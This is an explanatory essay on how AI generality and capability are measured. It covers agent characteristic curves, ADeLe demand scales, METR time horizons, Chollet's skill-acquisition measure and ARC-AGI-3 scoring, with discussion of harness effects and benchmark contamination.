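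The argument does support a modest conclusion, that anyone who reports an average over tasks should say what the weights are. Leike and Hutter had already shown why for universal intelligence, with a more surprising proof. A forecaster can name the tasks and the standard, so it doesn't follow that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors", as Majumdar calls them.

A claim can also hold for many distributions but not all, and Majumdar's framework lets a tester specify the class of distributions a claim covers. In the example with three environments, B has the higher average whenever the first environment has less than about 57% of the total weight. A tester can report that threshold instead of choosing a single set of weights, and readers who would give the first environment 20% or 40% can agree that B is better.

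## Can generality be measured separately from capability?

An average score doesn't show whether a system fails on easy tasks or hard ones, as Dhar and colleagues pointed out. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) replaces the average with two numbers. Capability measures how far up the scale of difficulty an agent gets, and generality measures how consistently it succeeds below that point. An agent can therefore score high on either one without scoring high on the other.

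They argue that evolution should favour agents that use their limited resources to cover all tasks up to some level of difficulty. If three situations are equally common and equally rewarding, an animal that copes with the two easier ones will usually do better than one that copes only with the hardest.

### Plotting success against difficulty

The tester needs a set of items whose difficulties are known, and plots the agent's success rate at each difficulty. The result is an agent characteristic curve. If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, the measures are:

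capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve

first moment: M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality: Γ = 1/S

The moment M grows when successes move to harder items. If an agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing harder, 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. The table applies the formulas to four imaginary agents on difficulties from 0 to 10.

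| Agent | Success rate | Ψ | M | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 100% up to 5, then 0% | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Sloping | Falls evenly from 100% at 0 to 0% at 10 | 5 | 16.7 | 2.9 | 0.35 | +0.82 |
| Flat | 50% at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Inverted | 0% up to 5, then 100% | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

All four have the same capability. For the flat agent, the area is 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the moment is 0.5 × 50 = 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5.

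If an agent's curve never rises, we can treat the agent as having a breaking point, a difficulty below which it succeeds and above which it fails, that varies between kinds of task. Capability is then the average breaking point, and spread is the standard deviation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this for breaking points that follow a bell curve. The flat agent's breaking point is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, so its average is 5 and its standard deviation is 5.

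Spread has the same units as difficulty, so a spread of 3 on a maze test can't be compared with a spread of 3 on a memory test. The normalised version, γ, compares an agent's squared spread with those of a flat curve and an inverted curve of the same capability. If difficulties run from 0 to q, these are Ψ(q − Ψ) and 2Ψ(q − Ψ), or 25 and 50 in the table. The paper defines γ as minus the square root of

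(S² − S²flat) / (S²inverted − S²flat)

For the step agent this fraction is (0 − 25)/(50 − 25) = −1, which has no real square root. The printed formula therefore has to take the square root of the fraction's absolute value and then restore its sign, which gives γ the intended range of −1 to +1. The paper calls agents with a negative γ "abstruse" because they do worse on the easier items.

Unlike an average score, capability doesn't depend on how many items the tester includes at each difficulty. The step agent scores 90% on a test with 90 easy items and 10 hard ones, and 10% on a test with 10 easy items and 90 hard ones, but its capability is 5 on both. High generality also makes an agent predictable. If the step agent solves a task, it will solve any easier one, and the more capable of two such agents solves everything the other does.

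The measure can detect a specialist even if nobody has named its speciality. Suppose each of the ten kinds of input in the earlier chess example has items at every difficulty from 0 to 10, and the engine solves all the chess items and no others. Its success rate is 10% at every difficulty, so its capability is 1 and its spread is 3. A beginner that solves every item up to difficulty 1 in all ten kinds also has a capability of 1, but its spread is 0.

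However, the engine's numbers, like its average, still depend on how much of the test is chess. On a test of only chess, it would succeed at every difficulty and have a spread of zero, like a perfectly general agent. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues want a definition that doesn't depend on the number of items in each domain or at each difficulty. Their definition meets this goal for difficulty but not for domains, so the tester still has to choose a broad range of tasks.

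### Two agents with the same average

A seemingly simpler approach is to call an agent general if its scores vary little from task to task. The paper tests this idea on two agents, A and B, that take six tasks of four items each. Both get 15 of the 24 items right, an average of 0.625. A scores 0.75 on three tasks and 0.5 on the other three, with a variance of 0.016. B scores 1 on three tasks, 0.75 on one and 0 on two, with a variance of 0.203, so A is far more general by this standard.

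The conclusion changes once the difficulties are known. B does well on the easy items, then its success rate falls sharply as difficulty rises. A fails equally often at every difficulty level, and its failures include every item in one domain, whose items are spread over several tasks. Suppose low, medium and high difficulty each take up one unit of the scale, and B fails one medium item and all the high ones. B's spread is then about 0.33. If A's success rate is 0.625 at all three levels, its spread is about 1.45, so B is much more general.

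Variance also depends on how the tester groups the items. If the 24 items are sorted into four domains of six, A scores 0 in its weak domain and averages 0.83 in the others. A's variance is now at least 0.13, about eight times as high as before, although its answers are the same. Like an average, variance requires scores that are comparable between tasks, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say they almost never are.

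### Experiments with people, animals and machines

In the largest human experiment, 496 people attempted 23 mazes, trying to find a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. The researchers calculated difficulty from features such as maze size, dot density and the number of steps needed. Mean normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% of the participants were abstruse. The researchers suggest that these people may have used strategies that work only for some mazes, such as always heading for the nearest cluster of dots or staying near the middle.

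Capability and normalised generality were almost unrelated in this experiment, with a correlation of 0.03. People who could solve hard mazes were about as likely as anyone else to be consistent on the easier ones. Factor analysis, a method for finding common causes behind a whole population's scores, found no factor that explained more than 12.3% of the variance. The new measure could still identify very general individuals, because it requires only one person's results.

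The letter-series experiment shows the separation more clearly. It reused results from 48 people on the C-test, whose difficulties come from Levin's Kt, and added 12 computer programs. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions in the letters reached capabilities between 11 and 12 but were less general than most of the people. They could continue some difficult series that fitted their method but failed on easy ones that followed a different pattern. MagicHaskeller, a program that learns rules from examples and wasn't designed for letter series, was near the middle of the human range on both measures. Among the people, normalised generality averaged 0.45 and had a correlation of 0.36 with capability.

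On a benchmark of simple environments that reward good actions, a basic learning algorithm was more general than people, although the two had similar capability.

The researchers reanalysed an earlier object-recognition study of 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks. A distorted picture of an object, such as a zebra, appeared for a tenth of a second, and the viewer then chose between two clear pictures. People had the highest capability and generality. People and macaques, but none of the networks, were right more than 60% of the time at all the lowest difficulties.

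Capability and normalised generality had a correlation of 0.92 here, but according to the paper, the design of the study might have caused this. The items covered only a small range of difficulty, so a more capable group would tend to have a curve that dropped steeply near the end of the range, and this alone could raise its generality. The data also combined the answers of many individuals, from groups of very different sizes.

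The paper's thirteen analyses also cover rats, orangutans, chess programs and video games. Across them, nine correlations between capability and normalised generality are between −0.2 and 0.2, which supports measuring the two separately. The results are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because mazes and letter series are each a single kind of task, so being "general" at mazes only means being consistent at mazes. The video-game analyses are broader, with 23 AI systems on 45 games in one of them, but their difficulty ratings are based on how well other players did.

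When a test is short, one or two answers can also change an individual's result a lot, and the maze test had only 23 items per person. Suppose a test has ten items, one for each unit of difficulty from 0 to 10, and an agent solves the easiest five. Its spread is 0. If it instead misses the easiest item and guesses the sixth correctly, it still scores five, but its spread rises to about 3.2, more than the sloping agent's. An error on a trivial item greatly lowers measured generality, whether it comes from a real gap in ability or a moment's inattention.

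### Who decides what is difficult?

The main weakness of the measure is that it depends on a scale of difficulty. The inverted agent fails all the items rated below 5 and solves all those above, so its γ is −1. If a different scale rated the same items in the opposite order, the same agent with the same answers would have a γ of +1.

Moravec's paradox suggests that a real machine could succeed more often as tasks get harder for humans, at least over part of the range. The measure would classify this machine as abstruse, although its results might be quite consistent on a scale based on the computation each task needs. Low generality on a human scale may mean only that different tasks are hard for the machine than for humans.

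Even two scales that put the items in the same order can give different results. Suppose agent C solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing beyond it, while agent D succeeds half the time at every difficulty from 0 to 10. C's capability is 4 and D's is 5. If a tester keeps the items in order but compresses the range from 4 to 10 into 4 to 6, D's capability falls to 3 while C's stays at 4. The result therefore depends on the distances between difficulties as well as their order, and the distances are harder to justify.

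Hernández-Orallo and colleagues made this kind of comparison with 419 classifiers, programs that sorted 150 iris flowers into three species by the sizes of their petals and sepals. One scale rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species. The other used the number of yes-or-no questions that a decision tree needed to classify the flower. The correlation between capability and normalised generality was −0.32 on the similarity scale and 0.11 on the decision-tree scale. The most capable classifier was a neural network on the similarity scale and a linear discriminant on the decision-tree scale. The most general classifier also differed between the two scales.

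A low γ could therefore mean that an agent is specialised or that the scale is wrong for it, and γ alone can't distinguish the two. The paper uses both explanations. It attributes some of the inconsistency on the mazes to people's strategies. When ten rats had to tell a new smell from up to 71 old ones, their mean normalised generality was only 0.28, and the paper took this as a reason to doubt that the number of smells strained a fixed memory capacity.

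Testers can avoid choosing a scale by calling an item difficult if most agents fail it, but the results then depend on which agents they include. For example, adding many copies of an unusual program would make the tasks it fails look hard and make the other agents look unusual. The authors prefer scales based on the tasks themselves or the resources needed to solve them. Levin's Kt, which is derived from computation alone, predicted reasonably well which letter series people found hard. The authors think a universal scale may be possible but don't claim to have one.

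### Rating tasks on eighteen scales

One response to this problem is to measure difficulty on several scales instead of one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven concern cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it.

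Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5+", and each level has a written description and three example questions. In the Sally-Anne test, for instance, a child must work out that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. The test may be at level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

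Using separate scales keeps some questions from being rated as more demanding of an ability than they are. If a benchmark question contains ten easy additions and requires all of them to be right, many systems will fail it, even though it needs no more skill with numbers than a single addition. In ADeLe, the extra work raises the question's volume rating, while its quantitative rating stays low.

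The language model GPT-4o rated every question on every scale, since paying people to do this would have been very expensive. Five people independently rated a sample and then agreed on a joint rating. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale. The researchers gave the full set of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks to 15 language models.

They then plotted each model's success rate against the demand on each scale, using only questions where no other demand was higher. A model's ability is the demand level at which its chance of success is 50%. The 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the model's average below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

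Ability estimates near the top of the scale are less certain because the set has few good questions at level 5 and above. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero by level 20, and they give this assumption half of the total weight. The assumption is reasonable, but it makes an ability estimate above 5 depend much more on the shape of the fitted curve than on questions the model failed.

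The profiles can predict success on new questions. In the paper's simplest example, a language model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question needs 4. For the real predictions, the researchers trained a separate statistical model for each language model. Each statistical model estimates the chance of a correct answer from a question's 19 ratings.

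They scored the predictions by how often a question the language model got right received a higher estimate than one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. They compared the ratings with a version of Llama trained to predict success directly from the text of a question.

| Questions to be predicted | ADeLe ratings | Llama trained on the text |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
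| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings had an advantage only on new tasks, where prediction is harder and more useful. This is some evidence that scales designed by people also capture what is difficult for machines, because otherwise the ratings would be little help in predicting results on an unfamiliar benchmark. But accuracy fell most for models trained to reason at length. On new benchmarks, the predictions scored 0.83 for GPT-4o and only 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most capable model in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions.

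A later version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Microsoft, whose researchers led the project, reports in *ADeLe*, its account of that version, about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 will succeed on new tasks. That is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly in the 2025 version, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time. Microsoft also reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the tests make very different demands. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on the scales to measure propensities, or what a system tends to do.

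ADeLe replaces a single generality score with a profile of scores on separate scales, but it covers only text questions. Its scales for spatial reasoning and for modelling other minds have few demanding questions, because existing benchmarks rarely include such questions. A model could score well across the profile and still fail at navigation, which the scales don't fully cover.

### Human working time as difficulty

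METR, the evaluation organisation, uses a much simpler scale, the time a task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate. For OpenAI's o3, the horizon at 50% success was about 110 minutes, meaning that it succeeded on about half of the tasks that take human experts that long. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself worked.

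To calculate a horizon, METR's researchers first timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, they then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve of its success against the logarithm of the human time. On that scale, an increase from 1 minute to 2 counts as the same step in difficulty as one from 4 hours to 8.

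The fitted curve is an agent characteristic curve with human time as the difficulty, and the horizon at 50% is close to a measure of capability. METR doesn't present the horizon as a measure of generality, but comparing horizons at two success rates gives an indication of spread. If a model's success rate fell from 100% to 0% at a single task length, its horizons at 50% and 80% would be the same. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

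If the curve has the standard logistic shape, those two points determine the rest of it. Human time doubles about 3.4 times between 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes. Success would then be about 91% on five-minute tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks, and would fall to 20% only at about 52 hours. The curve's spread, measured as a standard deviation, is about 4.5 doublings, or a factor of roughly 22 in human time. With such a gradual decline, the time a task takes a person is a rather weak guide to whether the model will complete it.

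The decline has several possible causes. A model might solve half of the five-hour tasks every time and never solve the others, which would suggest specialisation, or it might solve each task on half of its attempts, which would suggest unreliability. The spread is the same in both cases, and a time horizon combines them, but METR's repeated runs could help to tell them apart.

Errors in the human times can also flatten the curve. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and that many of its tasks are unrealistic. If the people were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the spread in doublings would stay the same. Errors that varied from task to task would put some easy tasks among the hard ones and increase the spread, even if the model were perfectly consistent.

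The horizon also measures consistency only within the kinds of work METR included. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that METR's tasks all involved software or research, while AI abilities vary greatly between types of task. It looks for similar trends in areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data. A model's curves for software and driving could both be steep, but if they dropped at very different human completion times, a combined curve would be flat.

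### METR's measurements in 2026

In January 2026, METR moved to a new set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error.

The new set soon became too easy for the best models as well. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so it failed too few to show where its curve dropped. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had recommended a range of difficulty wide enough for every agent's performance to reach its minimum on the hardest items, and METR's tasks no longer met this condition.

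On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports second-hand, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

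The results on tasks that require judgement were much worse. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training can explain part of the gap. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but this is much harder for a task like choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show.

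In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work at those companies are far shorter than the benchmark suggests. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These data aren't a neutral sample of work either, because employees choose which tasks to give to an AI. But they include the unclear goals and messy conditions that METR's older tasks mostly left out.

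METR has also tried measuring cost instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes about $2,500 of human labour, a figure it calls very uncertain. The six AI models it tested had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300.

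The results on judgement make it hard to treat human time as the only scale of difficulty. If a model can complete a week of programming but can't design a useful evaluation in the time a person would need, then either it is less general than its software horizon suggests or the two tasks differ in difficulty in a way that time doesn't measure. A tester could investigate this by rating tasks of both kinds on scales like ADeLe's and comparing pairs that match on everything except the need for judgement. If the model still failed mainly on the tasks that needed judgement, that would be a specific weakness that the length of its time horizon could not reveal.

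## Should a test reward skill or the ability to learn new skills?

A time horizon or a profile of abilities shows what a system can do when tested, regardless of how it gained those abilities. A model trained on millions of similar problems gets the same credit for an answer as one that has never seen such a problem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill is only the product of intelligence, and that a test of intelligence should instead measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

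### How developers can buy skill

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so the skill is good evidence of a more general ability to learn. Chollet thinks this inference fails for machines because developers can give a machine a skill without giving it that general ability. They can build the solution in, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or supply enormous amounts of training data. With unlimited data, even a lookup table that treats each new situation like the most similar stored one could play any video game well, but it would be useless in a situation unlike the stored ones.

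One of his real examples is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet ranks systems by how far they can get from what they already know:

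| Level of generalisation | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations with no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local, or robustness | New inputs of a familiar kind | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad, or flexibility | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers didn't foresee | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
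| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans |

He uses "generality" for extreme generalisation over the tasks that humans meet, and considers even this fairly specialised. People are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map. But at finding the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

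Chollet also wants tests to use tasks that are new to a system's developers as well as to the system. If an engineer works out how to solve one type of IQ puzzle and writes the method into a program, the program may solve thousands of puzzles that are new to it, but only by applying the engineer's reasoning.

### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

His formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, the K in Legg and Hutter's measure, which he writes as H. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when it has b to work from. If Sol is the shortest program that does a task well enough, then:

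- Priors, P, are the share of the information in Sol that the system has before training: P = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system)) / H(Sol).
- Experience, E, is the relevant information in the training data that is new to the system, added up over all training steps and divided by H(Sol).
- Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of Sol that would still be missing if one had both the initial system and the shortest program that gets every training example right: GD = H(Sol | training program, initial system) / H(Sol).

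The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is then

average over tasks of (value of the task × skill required × expected GD / (P + E))

The expectation covers every course of training the system might go through, and a course that doesn't bring the system to the required skill counts as zero.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 has the label False and 0.15 has the label True. The shortest rule that fits is "True if the number is above zero", but the next point is −0.1, which is True. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets this right. Chollet concludes that being prepared for an uncertain future takes extra length. (If −0.1 had been False, the short rule would have won, so the example doesn't show that storing old data is better in general.)

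Oddly, under this definition, a task adds nothing to the score if the shortest program that fits the training examples also works on every later case, because its generalization difficulty (GD) is then zero. A system that discovered a simple law of physics from a few measurements would get no credit if the law was the shortest program that fitted them, even though finding it was the hard part.

### Ten examples or ten million

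Suppose the shortest adequate program for a task is 1,000 bits long, and systems A and B both start with 200 bits of relevant information. A learns the task from ten examples, each of which gives it 80 new relevant bits. B needs ten million examples to reach the same skill. It absorbs so little from each one that it has to receive the same information many times. An average example contains 0.002 bits that are relevant and new to B, which adds up to 20,000 bits.

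| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10 | 10,000,000 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 20 |
| GD / (P + E) if GD is 0.5 for both | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| GD / (P + E) if GD is 0.05 for B | 0.5 | 0.0025 |

If generalisation difficulty is equal, A scores about 20 times as high as B, not a million times, because the formula counts information rather than examples. Chollet gives the example of a 100-step course in which a fast learner has absorbed everything after ten steps. Only those ten count as experience for the fast learner, while all 100 count for a slow learner that needs them.

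B's true score is probably lower than 0.025. Ten million examples cover most situations B will face later, so the shortest program that fits the examples would need little change to handle those situations. If this reduces GD to 0.05, A scores about 200 times as high as B.

A system C that starts with the complete solution from its developers has priors of 1 and needs no experience. Its P + E is therefore 1, the same as A's, but its score is zero because it doesn't have to generalise.

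Nobody can obtain such numbers for a real system, since H isn't computable and the value of each task is a subjective choice. Chollet presents the formula mainly as a guide to designing tests. In practice, he recommends comparing systems that have similar priors, on the same tasks and at a fixed level of skill. The system that reaches this level with less experience is more intelligent.

Yudkowsky made a related proposal in 2008, describing intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains. To measure optimisation power, he ranks all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them and finds the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Each halving of this share is worth one bit, so a system that reaches the best of 1,024 outcomes gets 10 bits. He then divides the bits by the resources used. A system that gets 10 bits in one hour scores 10 bits per hour, while one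 that takes 100 hours scores 0.1.

The two proposals measure efficiency in different resources. If A needs a month of computing to learn from its ten examples and B needs a day to learn from its ten million, B could score higher than A on Yudkowsky's measure and lower on Chollet's. Chollet says a definition could also include efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk, but his formula covers only information. Yudkowsky's measure has no term for novelty. It excludes Deep Blue only because it requires success in many domains, and somebody has to list and weight those domains.

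### From grids to games

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. The tasks assume only "core knowledge", the basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that people seem to be born with. All test-takers get the same few examples and each task has a different rule, so the share of tasks solved can serve as a proxy for learning efficiency, as long as nobody has practised.

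*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the ARC tests, reports that scores on the first test stayed below 20% until 2024. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but required longer chains of reasoning, so people needed about 300 seconds per task instead of about 30. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name had reached 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second by July 2026.

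The third version is a set of games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), by the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player must find out by trying things. Each game has several levels, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. To check that two games were really different, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

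ARC-AGI-3 counts actions. The score for a level is

(human baseline's actions / system's actions)²

so a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Levels that the system doesn't complete score zero. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the result and the last for 5/15. A system that is faster than the baseline can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, to make up for slower levels, but its result for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it has completed.

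A single score therefore combines completion with efficiency. A system that completes three of the five levels at the human rate gets 6/15, or 40%. A system that works out the whole game and completes all five levels, but takes about 1.6 times as many actions as the baseline, also gets 40%.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. This is only roughly true, because a player can also waste actions by planning badly in a game it already understands. The scoring also doesn't penalise internal computation, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so it leaves out most of what Yudkowsky would count as resources.

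### The human baseline

The foundation paid members of the public to play the games without instructions in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve all of them.

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did. People who gave up don't affect it. Someone who matched the baseline on every level would score 100%, but the average participant would almost certainly score less, since half of those who finish a level take more actions than the median and others don't finish at all.

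The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original, stricter baseline as the second-best of the ten players. Under the original rules, the best model at the March 2026 release was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.37%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. The order is reversed in the April version of *ARC-AGI-3*, where Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%, but both models scored close to zero in both cases.

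### One model, two scores

Scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record with 7.8% until 24 July 2026, when ARC Prize reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, each with a different harness.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives a model all the information it needs to solve a game, but the model keeps only the notes it writes down between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

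| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, as TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. On the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%.

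Sol's score also depended on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives 38.3% for Sol with these settings. This is nearly five times its official score, rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games.

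Some harnesses give a model unfair help. A team at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness contained strategies that suited some games, so the people who wrote it deserve part of the credit for the result. According to The Decoder, Chollet rules out harnesses of this sort but accepts general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for the test. Astra's adapter seems acceptable by this standard, because remembering one's own reasoning is useful for almost any long task.

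The adapter also fits Chollet's theory better. His formula applies to a complete learner, including its memory and how it updates that memory after each piece of feedback. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it plays, so anything it learns about a game has to be in its notes or its retained reasoning. Discarding the reasoning after each move removes part of the learner. The human players kept their train of thought from one move to the next without having to write it down.

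ARC Prize uses the standard harness because it wants a consistent way to compare companies' models, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The 62.7% is therefore the right number for ranking Astra against Opus 5. The 99.9% is a better estimate of how well a complete system built on Astra can learn such games, but it doesn't justify ranking that system above one built on Opus 5 until Opus 5 has had a comparable test.

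With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected a gap in action efficiency between people and AI to remain even after AI could solve the games.

The 62.7% run cost $26,098, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games, while the human players cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses. ARC Prize adds that most of the players' fee pays for their time. It puts the cost of electricity equal to the energy a player's brain uses in a whole session at 0.6 cents.

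### Practising for the test

On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who calls the model a step change in how efficiently it learns to solve new environments. The scores support this claim only if the games differed in more than details from what Astra had been trained on.

Chollet's original design relied on tasks for which outsiders couldn't easily generate more training data, but models can now generate it. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer can have a model invent millions of new grid puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as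 green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

In Chollet's formula, practice of this kind increases the priors and leaves less to generalise. GD can't be higher than 1 − P, because the initial system already supplies the rest of the solution. If P + E is 1, a system with priors of 0.2 can score up to 0.8 on a task, but one with priors of 0.9 can score at most 0.1. Both systems would get the same percentage on a benchmark, because it records only whether they solved the task and how many actions they took.

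ARC-AGI-3 has some protection against this. The public games are easier than the private ones and share few mechanics with them, so training on the public games should help less. A developer could still invent thousands of similar games and train on those. The foundation says its official leaderboard will discount gains from such targeting as far as possible, which is hard to do for a model whose training data it can't inspect. The Decoder raises the same doubt about Claude Opus 5 and reports that the model's gains were narrower on Witness, a private puzzle benchmark.

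The human players weren't complete beginners either. Many adults have played puzzle games and have probably learned to press every key to see what happens. It is therefore fair for the machine to have some practice too, although a model could train on millions of games, while a person might have played a few hundred.

Astra's score is strong evidence that it can work out the rules of an unseen game of this type with very little play, but weaker evidence that it would learn as efficiently in a setting it had not been trained for. Scores on any format are most informative early on, before developers have had time to prepare for it. Testers could keep a new format secret and give each model a single attempt, but they would have to replace the format once developers knew what it looked like.

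### When skill matters more

For many purposes, it doesn't matter how a system became good at a task. A patient wants the scan read correctly, whether the system learned from ten scans or ten million. A system that can break into a power company's network is dangerous even if its training was very inefficient. Morris and colleagues likewise hold that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. Chollet himself accepts that skill is the right measure if people only want the system to do the task as originally specified.

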